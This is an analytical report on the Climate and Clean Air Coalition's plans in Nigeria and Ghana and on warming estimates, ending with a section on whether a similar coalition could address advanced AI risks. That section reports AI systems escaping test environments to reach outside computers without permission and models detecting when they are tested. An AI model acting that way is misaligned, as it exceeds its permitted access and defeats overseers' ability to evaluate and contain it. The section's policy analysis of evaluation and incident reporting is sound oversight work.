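Nigeria began planning in June 2015, when its environment ministry signed an agreement with the coalition and set up a coordination office. The office consulted other ministries, companies and NGOs from 2016 to 2018, and the Federal Executive Council, chaired by the president, approved the plan in 2019.

People interviewed by the Potsdam researchers gave several reasons why it got that far. Responsibility had moved from the ministry's pollution control department to its climate change department, whose director was good at winning over other ministries. The coalition's experts asked each ministry to name one official for the work. The budget ministry, whose consent was essential, became more willing once it saw estimates of the health cost savings.

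According to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Nigeria* project page, the plan's 22 measures would cut black carbon by 83% and methane by 61% by 2030 if the country carried out all of them. Nigeria's 2021 climate pledge promised about half as much, with cuts of 42% for black carbon and 28% for methane, according to the Coalition's *Increasing implementation of actions to achieve Nigeria's SLCP targets*.

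Even those cuts are relative to projected emissions. If methane emissions would otherwise grow by 39%, a 28% cut would only return them to their starting level (1.39 × 0.72 = 1.00). Nigeria's population is growing quickly, so its government could keep the promise without reducing emissions much below today's level.

The estimates of lives saved are also hard to reconcile. The coalition expected the full plan to prevent 7,000 premature deaths by 2030, but it expects the weaker pledge to prevent over 30,000 a year. The larger figure includes the effects of cleaner cooking, and most of those deaths would be among infants, so the two estimates are probably based on different kinds of exposure to smoke. Anyone using them to persuade a finance ministry should explain the difference.

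Funding Nigeria's plan has been a problem from the start. UNEP's *Nigeria's National Action Plan (NAP) to Reduce Short-Lived Climate Pollutants* includes an excerpt in which the planners suggested that public funds "could" pay for the measures, which did not amount to a budget. The coalition later hired a consultant for 15 months to help ministries write funding proposals, among other tasks. In 2022 it began another project to get the measures into the national budget, and acknowledged that "substantial barriers remain".

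The coalition reports some early action, including programmes to replace traditional brick kilns, handle livestock manure better and reduce sulphur in fuel, but gives no figures for the emissions these avoided. Nigeria's plan included a target to end gas flaring by 2020, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Nigeria's National Action Plan To Reduce Short-Lived Climate Pollutants* (2023). Nigeria missed that deadline, and much of the 70% fall in flaring since 2000 may have come before the plan existed.

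Nigeria's regulation of methane from oil and gas is the best candidate for a law that grew out of the plan. The planners wanted to halve these emissions by 2030, and the government had draft rules less than three years after it approved the plan. But the coalition had also given Nigeria separate help on oil and gas, which may have led to the rules instead. If the drafters took their measures from the plan, comparing the two texts should show it.

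Enforcement and measurement have been slower. Nigeria's environmental enforcement agency set out in 2019 to halve air pollution through better compliance. Its head later said it proposed to assess how far the air pollution rules were being applied, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition. Officials began setting up a system to measure and verify emissions of these pollutants only in December 2024, Nairametrics' *Climate Change* (2024) reported, more than five years after the plan's approval. ATPS's *Nigeria NDC Stakeholder Mapping and Analysis Report* (2025) said that in July 2025 many Nigerian institutions still had no dedicated climate staff, which made it harder to collect data.

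Six years after the plan, the Government of Nigeria's latest climate pledge, *Nigeria NDC 3.0* (2025), has a section on short-lived climate pollutants. The evidence that these pollutants have a lasting place in Nigeria's documents is stronger than the evidence that Nigerians are emitting less of them.

### In Ghana, several organisations claim the foundations

Ghana, another founding member, had its plan ready in 2018, and the environment minister approved it, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Ghana* page on national planning. A task force from several ministries worked on the plan, and officials learned to use LEAP-IBC themselves. Ghana then became the first country to include black carbon and other air pollutants in the greenhouse gas inventory it sends to the UN. This is a lasting change in what the government does, and it closely fits the training.

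The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Ghana Moves from Planning to Implementing a Future With Dramatically Fewer SLCPs* (2023) estimates that the 16 measures in Ghana's plan would cut methane by 56% and black carbon by 61% if fully carried out. They include distributing 2 million efficient stoves, reducing the burning of forest and savannah, and introducing soot-free buses. Ghana depended on outsiders for some of the measures. For example, it hoped the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in poorer countries, would pay for 600 extra buses.

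Ghana put many similar measures into the climate pledge it updated in 2021. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Ghana* page, about the country's methane roadmap, describes the coalition's work from 2014 to 2021 as the basis for that stronger pledge. But the UN Development Programme (UNDP) also supported the revision with money and expertise, according to its *Independent Country Programme Evaluation*. UNDP's *NDC SP Ghana Country Case Study* (2025) describes the agency's own programme, which began in 2018, as the foundation for expanding Ghana's climate action.

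Both claims may be partly true. The coalition started four years earlier and focused on methane and soot, so it probably had more influence on those parts of the pledge. UNDP worked on the pledge as a whole and on the institutions behind it.

Ghana finished its plan without settling how to pay for it. The coalition's *Supporting Ghana's NDC update* describes a follow-up project that still had to work out which actions would put the measures into practice and how much they would cost. By 2023 the coalition reported that Ghana was struggling to raise money, coordinate its ministries and involve private companies. It put the minimum investment at $9.3 million, which is surely a misprint for billion. The pledge includes 1,500 electric buses by 2030, and $9.3 million would allow only $6,200 for each bus even if nothing were spent on the other measures.

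Ghana has got further with regulation. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition lists projects in Ghana to train people to apply rules on petroleum, biomass stoves and cooling appliances. Stoves were a priority in the 2018 plan, so the plan may have contributed to the stove rules. Training inspectors and manufacturers is closer to enforcement than most of what the coalition paid for in Mexico or Nigeria. Ghana would need figures on how many stoves on sale meet the standard to show that the training worked.

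Ghana's government has already chosen indicators that could provide some of this evidence. More than 20 of its 53 output indicators directly concern these pollutants, including the number of households with improved stoves, the share of gas that companies flare and the number of landfills that recover methane. If Ghana publishes those figures every year, outsiders will be able to track whether each measure in the plan is carried out. For now, the cuts the coalition gives for both Ghana and Nigeria are projections.

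### Are the plans just paper?

Critics can point to evidence that the plans changed little. Mexico has produced three plans or strategies since 2013, and its officials said the first led to little. Nigeria took more than five years to start verifying the emissions its plan was supposed to cut. Malley, who helped deliver the planning support, said in 2022 that the coalition had to focus over the next ten years on making sure all this work was "not for nothing".

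In the coalition's defence, many of these countries began without the emissions counts a government needs to set sensible limits or the staff it needs to enforce them. Malley also argued that trained officials can reuse the same analysis, whereas a government without them may hire one set of consultants for climate and another for air quality. His argument holds for Côte d'Ivoire, where officials began work on a national plan with the coalition in 2015 and the government later based its revised climate pledge on the same analysis. The Maldives included 22 of its plan's 28 measures in its climate pledge.

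This is a better defence of inventories and staff than of national plans. Moldova's fuel limits followed a survey of its fuel and imported vehicles, and West Africa's followed technical workshops. In both cases officials needed information about one sector, not a ranking of measures for the whole economy. A government that already wants to clean up diesel can probably start without such a ranking.

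A national plan is more useful when ministries disagree about priorities or when nobody is responsible for the problem. Nigeria's planning process brought the budget ministry into the discussion, which a project on trucks alone might not have done. Even there, cabinet approval did not secure the money. Governments would find it much harder to ignore a plan that names the ministry responsible for each measure and the budget line that will fund it.

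Researchers could test whether endorsing a plan makes a difference by comparing countries that endorsed one with those that had only an inventory. The coalition had worked with 37 countries by 2022, but by late 2025 Aghaji put the number with endorsed plans at only "over 15". For each country, researchers could count the regulations and funded programmes adopted in the five years after its inventory. Governments that endorse plans are probably keener to act anyway, so the comparison would overstate the plans' effect. If it still showed little difference, the coalition would have good reason to spend less on them.

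The coalition has changed its approach and now pays, through the Accelerator, for a team inside each participating government. Mexico and Nigeria are among the first seven countries, which share an initial $25 million, or about $3.6 million each if split equally, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria joins $25m global push to curb methane, super pollutants*. Both countries have had plans for years, so the programme will help to show whether a lack of staff and money was holding them back. If the teams still can't get measures into law, the more likely obstacle is the one INECC met in Mexico, where the ministry with the power to act was reluctant to use it.

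## How much warming was at stake, and did the focus draw effort from carbon dioxide?

The coalition's founders relied on UNEP's 2011 estimate that cutting methane and black carbon could reduce warming by about 0.5°C by 2050. Later studies mostly estimated a smaller benefit, partly because they assumed emissions would be lower even without the extra measures. If work on these pollutants slowed cuts in carbon dioxide, the delay could cancel some or all of the benefit.

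### Where the 0.5°C came from

*Mitigating Near-Term Climate Change while Advancing Human Development* (Shindell, 2013) reports that the assessors analysed about 400 measures and judged 16 of them the best targets. They chose the soot measures for their potential to reduce warming. Many other ways to clean the air would reduce warming less or even add to it.

The assessors used the GAINS model to compare emissions if every country adopted all 16 measures by 2030 with emissions in a reference scenario, then used climate models to estimate how the difference would affect temperature. The result depends heavily on the reference scenario. *Disentangling the effects of CO2 and short-lived climate forcer mitigation* (Rogelj, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2014) describes UNEP's scenario as pessimistic about air pollution controls, much like one in which governments stop tightening their rules. It adds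 that early studies held the benefit constant after 2030, whatever happened to carbon dioxide.

The 0.5°C figure is therefore close to a best case. IIASA, which owns GAINS, gives it as "up to 0.5 degrees". The world is also far behind the assumed timetable, since methane emissions had still not begun to fall in 2025.

### Why later estimates differ

Smith and Mizrahi (2013), in *Near-term climate mitigation by short-lived forcers*, found a much smaller benefit, 0.16°C, even with the largest feasible cuts in methane and black carbon. Rogelj and his co-authors added HFCs and looked ahead to 2100. The coalition's latest figure comes from UNEP's *Hidden assets* (2026), an economic assessment that the Trust Fund helped pay for.

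| Published | Warming avoided | What the world cuts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | About 0.5°C by 2050 | Methane and black carbon, by 2030 | Little further tightening of air pollution rules |
| 2013 | 0.16°C by 2050 (range 0.04 to 0.35) | Methane and black carbon, from 2015 to 2035 | A reference scenario from a different model |
| 2014 | About 0.9°C by 2100, or 0.5°C if the world also cuts carbon dioxide | Methane, black carbon and HFCs | Planned rules, with poorer countries gradually catching up |
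| 2026 | 0.34°C by 2050 (range 0.1 to 0.6) | All of these and carbon dioxide | Current and planned policies |

The 2026 figure is not an update of the 2011 one, because four of its 25 measures are meant mainly to cut carbon dioxide: renewable power, electric vehicles, and greater energy efficiency in industry and homes. Those four would also prevent about 33 million tonnes of methane a year in 2050, largely because the world would produce less coal, oil and gas.

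The same overlap explains much of the gap between the two results from 2014. Fossil fuel sources that also emit carbon dioxide produce between 55 and 65% of the most strongly warming black carbon from energy use. A rule requiring soot filters on buses would achieve nothing extra once a city had replaced its diesel buses with electric ones. In scenarios that keep warming below 2°C, Rogelj and colleagues found that early soot measures lowered the century's peak temperature by less than 0.02°C, or just under 0.05°C with a more pessimistic reference scenario. They assumed that black carbon warms the climate strongly, so the small result doesn't come from understating its effect.

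Soot measures do more in the short run, with 0.05 to 0.11°C of cooling by 2030 in the same study. Methane cuts have a larger and more lasting effect, accounting for about 0.7°C of the benefit in 2100 if the world does nothing about carbon dioxide, and 0.4°C if it acts.

Cooling particles are the largest source of uncertainty. The top of Smith and Mizrahi's range is possible only if particles of all kinds have had little overall effect on the climate so far. The 2014 study tested what would happen if governments also imposed strict limits on sulphur dioxide, which forms cooling particles. The cooling lost through these limits outweighed the benefit of the whole soot package.

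The 25 measures in *Hidden assets* would cut sulphur dioxide by about 70% by 2050. This would save many lives, but it would also remove some of the cooling that sulphur pollution causes. That is probably one reason the package would avoid less warming by mid-century than the 16 measures were projected to, even though it includes carbon dioxide. The 2026 estimate also starts 15 years later, and its reference scenario already includes policies adopted since 2011.

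These four studies share some of their models, so they are not four independent checks. Smith (2015) describes a method that uses the GCAM model for emissions and a simple climate model called MAGICC for temperature. The Rogelj study also used MAGICC, and UNEP used GAINS again in 2026. Better temperature records won't settle the matter soon either. According to *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation*, even if all human-caused black carbon were removed, the effect on temperature would take a decade to show up clearly against natural variation.

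Campaigners often made the larger claim that action on all four pollutants could halve the rate of warming. *The Need for Speed* (2013), from the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, applied this claim to the next 30 to 40 years. In the 2014 study, methane cuts slowed warming between 2010 and 2050 by 20 to 30%, soot measures by 5 to 10%, and avoiding the growth in HFCs by about another 5 to 10%. These add up to roughly 30 to 50%, so "half" is the top of the range.

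### What a delay costs

If the world emits 10 units of methane a year and methane lasts 12 years on average, the amount in the air settles at 10 × 12 = 120 units. Halving emissions permanently would bring that amount down towards 60, where it would stay. The temperature would be lower than it would otherwise have been, but the cut wouldn't keep producing new cooling every decade.

Suppose the world also emits 10 units of carbon dioxide a year, and that all of it stays in the air. Oceans and plants actually absorb part of it, but enough remains for the total to keep growing. The table shows what happens if the world halves emissions of each gas now or in ten years.

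| | After 30 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Methane in the air, halved now | 65 | 60 |
| Methane in the air, halved in year 10 | 71 | 61 |
| Carbon dioxide added, halved now | 150 | 300 |
| Carbon dioxide added, halved in year 10 | 200 | 350 |

After 60 years, almost none of the extra methane from delayed cuts is still in the air, but delaying carbon dioxide cuts has left 50 extra units of carbon dioxide that later cuts of the same size won't remove.

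The 2014 study found the same pattern with realistic emissions. Waiting three decades to cut methane made little difference to the century's peak temperature, as long as the cuts came eventually. Each decade of delay in cutting carbon dioxide added about 0.17°C of warming that lasted for centuries. Smith and Mizrahi expected the largest feasible cuts in methane and soot to reduce warming in 2050 by roughly the same amount.

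Delaying cuts to methane or soot still does harm. People live through hotter decades in the meantime, and UNEP points out that later action can't bring back lives and harvests already lost. Those nearer-term harms are the main reason to act quickly on these pollutants, while the final temperature matters more in the case for cutting carbon dioxide quickly.

The same arithmetic has led some governments to adopt or consider smaller methane cuts. In the example, steady emissions keep the amount in the air at 120 units, which causes little additional warming. On that reasoning, a country with high emissions could call itself "temperature neutral" after only a small cut. *Why are scientists worried about the new global methane rules* (Das, 2026) reports that 42 climate scientists objected to this reasoning because it ignores the warming that the existing 120 units cause. New Zealand has adopted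 a target of "no additional warming" and lowered its 2050 goal for cutting methane from biological sources such as livestock from 24–47% to 14–24%. Ireland, a coalition member, was considering a similar approach in 2026.

### What the measures would cost and return

*Hidden assets* puts the cost of all 25 measures at about 0.7% of the world's GDP over the coming decade, falling to 0.5% by the end of the century. Each dollar spent would yield about $15 in benefits. About $4 of that would be market benefits, such as lower healthcare spending and higher productivity. The other $11 is the value that economists place on things people don't buy directly, such as a longer life.

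Down To Earth reported the figures as $4 for markets and $15 for society, which could suggest a total of $19. In the assessment, governments could gain up to $10 trillion in health benefits by removing the obstacles that slow the measures down. Much of that is the value of a better quality of life, but Down To Earth wrote that better health alone could add $10 trillion to the economy by 2040. Similarly, a benefit of 4.5% of GDP in 2050 doesn't necessarily mean that GDP would rise by that much, because UNEP uses GDP to compare the size of benefits.

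The 15-to-1 ratio varies by region and over time. It is 3 to 1 in a region made up of the EU, Britain and their close neighbours, and 26 to 1 in southern Africa. Global benefits would be 2.8% of GDP in 2035, about four times the cost, and over 20 times the cost by 2100. Market benefits alone would cover the cost in 8 of the 15 regions.

UNEP left out the cost of persuading people to eat less meat, although this change provides over a fifth of the methane cuts in 2050. It also counted the cost of building and running equipment but not the wider losses when higher prices reduce economic activity. UNEP says such losses typically add about 50% to the cost of environmental policies. If they did so for all 25 measures, the return would fall from $15 to $10 per dollar, and the market part from $4 to about $2.70. But UNEP also omitted several harms from pollution that are hard to value, and it thinks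 its estimate of the benefits is more likely too low than too high.

Cleaner air provides most of the benefit in the early years and still provides nearly 45% of it in 2100, so much of the economic case would hold even if the climate benefit were as small as Smith and Mizrahi estimated. But the ratios describe a worldwide programme that includes rebuilding the power supply, so they don't measure the return on the coalition's own grants.

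### Did the coalition distract from carbon dioxide?

Even before the coalition began, some in the Arctic Council's working group feared that a focus on short-lived pollutants would be a distraction, because governments would take the cheaper and more popular measures and put off the harder ones.

There were some grounds for this fear. Rogelj and his co-authors criticised a 2012 *Foreign Affairs* article by Victor, Kennel and Ramanathan for spreading the idea that these measures would buy time for carbon dioxide cuts. They also rejected a suggestion in UNEP's 2011 follow-up report that soot measures would allow higher greenhouse gas emissions in 2020 without breaching the 2°C limit. So at least one document behind the idea, published shortly before the coalition's launch, treated the two kinds of cut as partly interchangeable. UNEP's main 2011 assessment, however, had warned against treating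 them that way.

The coalition's founders and campaigners agreed with the main assessment. IGSD's *Study Confirms Need to Cut CO2 as Well as Short-Lived Pollutants* put the benefit of cutting methane, soot and ozone at 0.5 to 0.6°C, but said temperatures would keep rising through the century without aggressive carbon dioxide cuts. Scientists close to the coalition also helped correct the earlier claims. Markus Amann, who had sat on the coalition's scientific panel from the start, and Drew Shindell, who now chairs it, co-wrote the 2014 study.

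Some supporters, including Molina, Ramanathan and Zaelke in 2014, went further and argued that success on these pollutants would "build momentum" for the climate treaty due in Paris in 2015. The order of events gives this claim little support, because formal talks on HFCs opened only a month before the Paris conference and governments adopted the Kigali Amendment ten months after it.

According to the 2018 interviews by Unger and her colleagues, some members initially hoped for an alternative to the UN negotiations. This is evidence of a motive to compete with those talks, but not that any government did less in them as a result. The talks produced the Paris Agreement almost four years after the coalition began, though no one knows whether governments would have agreed on more without the coalition.

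There is no good evidence that the coalition diverted effort from carbon dioxide, but nobody seems to have tested this properly. The coalition can't have displaced much money, because UNEP expects the world's existing climate and clean air policies to cost nearly $10 trillion a year by 2030, about 400,000 times the coalition's 2025 budget. Officials' time is scarcer, and in a small ministry the person who compiles the soot inventory may otherwise have worked on the power sector.

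Even a small diversion of effort from carbon dioxide could matter. If the coalition's effect by 2050 were 1% of Smith and Mizrahi's 0.16°C, or 0.0016°C, then at 0.17°C per decade, delaying the world's action on carbon dioxide by about five weeks would cancel it. A change in what large countries promised could cause a worldwide delay of that length, though a few distracted officials could not.

The focus on short-lived pollutants would most plausibly draw effort from carbon dioxide through combined targets. If a country has pledged to cut its greenhouse gases by 100 million tonnes and then finds 20 million tonnes of methane cuts it hadn't planned, it can drop 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide cuts and still meet its pledge. Most countries in the Global Methane Pledge cover methane only through a combined target, and the coalition has helped 34 countries update their climate pledges. Researchers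 could check whether those countries raised their overall targets by at least as much as the added methane measures would cut. Where a target stayed the same, the new methane cuts may have replaced cuts in carbon dioxide.

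## Could a coalition like this work for specific risks from advanced AI?

The Climate and Clean Air Coalition started with four advantages. UNEP's assessors had already listed 16 measures, many of them cheap. A country that cut its soot got cleaner air whatever its neighbours did. Officials could count kilns and measure tonnes emitted and sulphur in fuel, though the numbers were often poor. Every tonne cut helps a little, so six countries could begin without waiting for China or India.

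AI governance as a whole is too broad to compare with the coalition's work. Four narrower jobs are closer in scale to cleaning up brick kilns: agreeing on how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, telling other governments about accidents, letting outside evaluators into AI companies, and slowing the use of AI to build more AI. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each job meets the coalition's conditions.

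| | Known, cheap measures? | Does acting alone pay? | Can outsiders measure it? | Does it work if some stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Partly | Only what people report | Partly |
| Outside evaluators | Yes | Perhaps | Partly | Partly |
| Slowing automated AI development | No | Rarely | There is no agreed unit | Hardly |

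This analogy can show where a similar body for AI would run into trouble, but not that it would succeed. Even with all four advantages, the coalition can point to few emission cuts that it clearly caused.

### What happens if one company stays out

If countries that produce 60% of the world's methane halved their emissions, the total would fall by 30% even if nobody else did anything. Some AI risks work in much the same way. Suppose six companies each have a 2% chance a year of a severe accident with a system they are testing, and that the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident is:

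*1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4%*

If five of the six companies halve their risk and the sixth does nothing, the chance falls to 6.8%. If all six halved their risk, the chance would be 5.9%, so five companies can get most of the benefit.

Some of that gain would disappear if customers left the five careful companies and the sixth ran more systems to serve them, just as an oil company's leaks can continue after it sells the leaking sites to a buyer outside the methane partnership. But the sixth company's risk would have to rise from 2% to nearly 7% to cancel the whole gain. Real accidents may be less independent than this calculation assumes, since companies that use similar methods can make the same mistake.

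Partial membership helps much less when the danger is that an ability exists at all. If one company releases a model that can help people make weapons, the other five can do little to contain the danger by being cautious. The four jobs differ mainly in which of these two kinds of risk they address.

### Agreeing on how to test models

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. According to the UK government, members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

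The coalition's founders may have chosen the word "pollutants" partly to win support from both American parties. Dropping "safety" from the network's name may similarly have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, although the British government attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice and met in Seoul. The guidance is for independent evaluators, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The guidance explains how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), keep records and find faults in the test itself. It also covers elicitation (getting the best performance a model is capable of).

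Elicitation matters because two honest evaluators can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will probably report that the model can't do it. An evaluator who allows 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success:

*1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%*

A government that compared the two reports without knowing the number of attempts might conclude that the second model was far more dangerous, even though both reports tested the same model. Shared rules on settings and scoring prevent this kind of error, as a common inventory method does for soot emissions.

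Members have also published on questions the guidance leaves open. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI product, including the software around the model. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test's methods, except details that could help someone build a weapon or let developers train a model on the test questions. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to begin with the decision their results are meant to inform.

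The guidance covers how to measure a model's abilities, but a government still has to decide which results should stop a release. Nobody has a list of cheap remedies comparable to UNEP's 16 measures. But measurement can be useful before there are limits to enforce, as the coalition's HFC inventories may have been before the Kigali Amendment.

The guidance is an output, and its publication doesn't show that testing has changed. To measure its effect, the network could have several institutes test the same model separately, before and after they adopt the guidance, and compare how far their scores differ each time. A narrower spread afterward would be good evidence that shared methods had helped. This trial would be far easier to run than a comparison of soot emissions between coalition members and non-members.

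Britain's experience suggests that a government can gain a lot by testing models even if others don't. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that it shares its findings with the companies so they can fix the gaps. When the AI company Anthropic withheld a model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. The institute has roughly 100 staff and has received £360 million (about $480 million) from Britain. Its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year, less than half of the coalition's 2025 budget.

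That access depends on companies' goodwill, so the network needs cooperation from AI developers as well as governments. It doesn't need every government to join. Without China, it would learn less about Chinese models, but its members could still test those that developers publish openly. A country that stays out can keep its own methods and weaknesses private, and can probably still use the published guidance. But it gains no obvious commercial advantage over the members, so they have little reason to stop cooperating.

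National rivalry exists even in this network. The American centre said it would "advocate for U.S. interests" there, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency it belongs to. But the centre also hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego and drew on its own draft guidance there. These actions are better evidence of participation than the US listing in the coalition's partner directory.

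### Telling another government about an accident

Several AI systems escaped their test environments in 2026 and reached outside computers without permission. When those computers are in another country, its government may mistake an accident for an attack. After a summit in September, the White House announced a "communication channel" with China for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

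The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described establishing the channel as one aim of the coming talks in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also listed sharing good practice in testing advanced models, so the two governments' work may partly overlap with the network's.

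The measure is cheap, since it needs some technical staff, a secure line and an agreed form. Getting the information is harder. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

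Under Chan's threshold, officials might go years without sending a message and then have to use an untested system during an emergency. Under Triolo's, they would get regular practice, but companies and governments would have to disclose more near misses, some of which would reveal weaknesses in their security.

Counting reports would also be a poor measure of success. Suppose one country has 10 serious incidents and reports 9, while another has 30 and reports 6. The first would look more dangerous because it reported a larger share of its incidents. Oil companies faced the same problem when better measurement raised their reported methane emissions. An evaluator could better judge success by estimating the share of known incidents each country reported and the time between discovery and notification.

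Satellites can detect methane leaks that companies haven't reported, but nothing comparable can detect an AI accident that stays inside a laboratory. If the system reaches computers elsewhere, their owners may notice, so incidents that cross a border are easier to check than those that don't. A channel limited to cross-border incidents would cover less, but both sides would have more reason to trust it.

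Domestic reporting rules would benefit each country even if the other shared nothing, because a regulator who hears about one company's accident can warn the others before they repeat it. Sharing information internationally offers less to a government that does it alone, since that government gives a rival sensitive information and may get nothing back. A government that stays silent protects its secrets and may still receive the other side's warnings. But it also risks retaliation for something it didn't intend, which is a good reason for both nuclear powers to take part.

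Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. The Shenzhen meeting in November did produce a verbal understanding, whereas the coalition's ministers put their promises in writing. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

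Other countries also have a stake in incident reporting, but a two-country channel excludes them. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed a wider arrangement, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They wanted an international body to set rules for containing AI systems with hacking abilities and to keep a registry of significant incidents, which it would eventually make public. They also wanted companies to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first. This is the nearest AI equivalent to a soot filter, because it is a known technical measure that an inspector can check. But it is a greater burden on companies than a filter, because a disconnected model can't do much of the work they want to test.

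### Letting outsiders into AI companies

Until recently, independent evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that isn't enough. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and some of the most severe accidents could happen then. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may detect that it is being tested, which makes the result less reliable. Apollo is paid to do this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its first two points would hold whoever did the testing.

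In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every company at the frontier of AI give outside evaluators "employee-like" access, and he committed Anthropic to doing so even if others didn't. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would adopt the approach too. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

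Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the terms, citing a TechCrunch report. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic gave up the right to block them. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove certain information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR can then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

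METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has created two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can still publish without approval. Those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers should therefore check which level a report comes from, as they should with the oil companies' methane figures.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR had worked on several reviews of the company's risk reports over the previous year, and those reviews provide a baseline for judging whether the extra access matters. METR could publish the problems it found from inside that it had missed, or could not have seen, from outside. It could also count the safety commitments it was able to check, the incidents the company had failed to record, and the days between a warning and a repair.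 Like fuel samples and inspection records, these measures would help show whether the company is following its rules, but not how dangerous a model is.

Amodei says being the first to adopt a responsible practice helps a company attract staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The only evidence for the mechanism here is Amodei's account of his own company. Evaluators may benefit a company more directly by finding a fault before it causes an expensive accident.

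A company that refuses evaluation keeps its secrets and avoids embarrassing reports. It may also move faster, since its engineers don't have to answer an evaluator's questions. Customers and recruits can punish it only if they can tell it apart from companies that accept evaluation, so vague standards help the companies that do the least. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition had a similar problem, since active and inactive partners had the same standing.

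The first test came on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz called the assessors credible partners but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the first phase might lead to fuller access.

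The usefulness of an evaluator's formal access also depends on whether staff feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that account. Whichever account is right, an evaluator should ask employees confidentially whether they are willing to report problems.

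The same report raised the unsettled question of who pays the evaluators. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it assesses. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that relies on a few companies for work still has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Companies could pay into a common fund run by someone else, as the coalition's donors do. But a fund for evaluators should not let donors join its funding committee, as the coalition does, because companies could then help choose their own evaluators.

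In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to the whole arrangement, asking whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei accepts part of this. He would pursue voluntary standards alongside legislation, because laws take time. Evaluators could also give legislators evidence about which rules work, as long as companies don't use the evaluators' presence to argue that no law is needed.

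### Slowing automated AI development

Companies increasingly use AI systems to help design and train the next ones. If this speeds up progress and produces AI systems that are better at research, people may have less and less time to find faults. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, was about tools for slowing this process. Two months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

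Embedded evaluators were the first of his three steps. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

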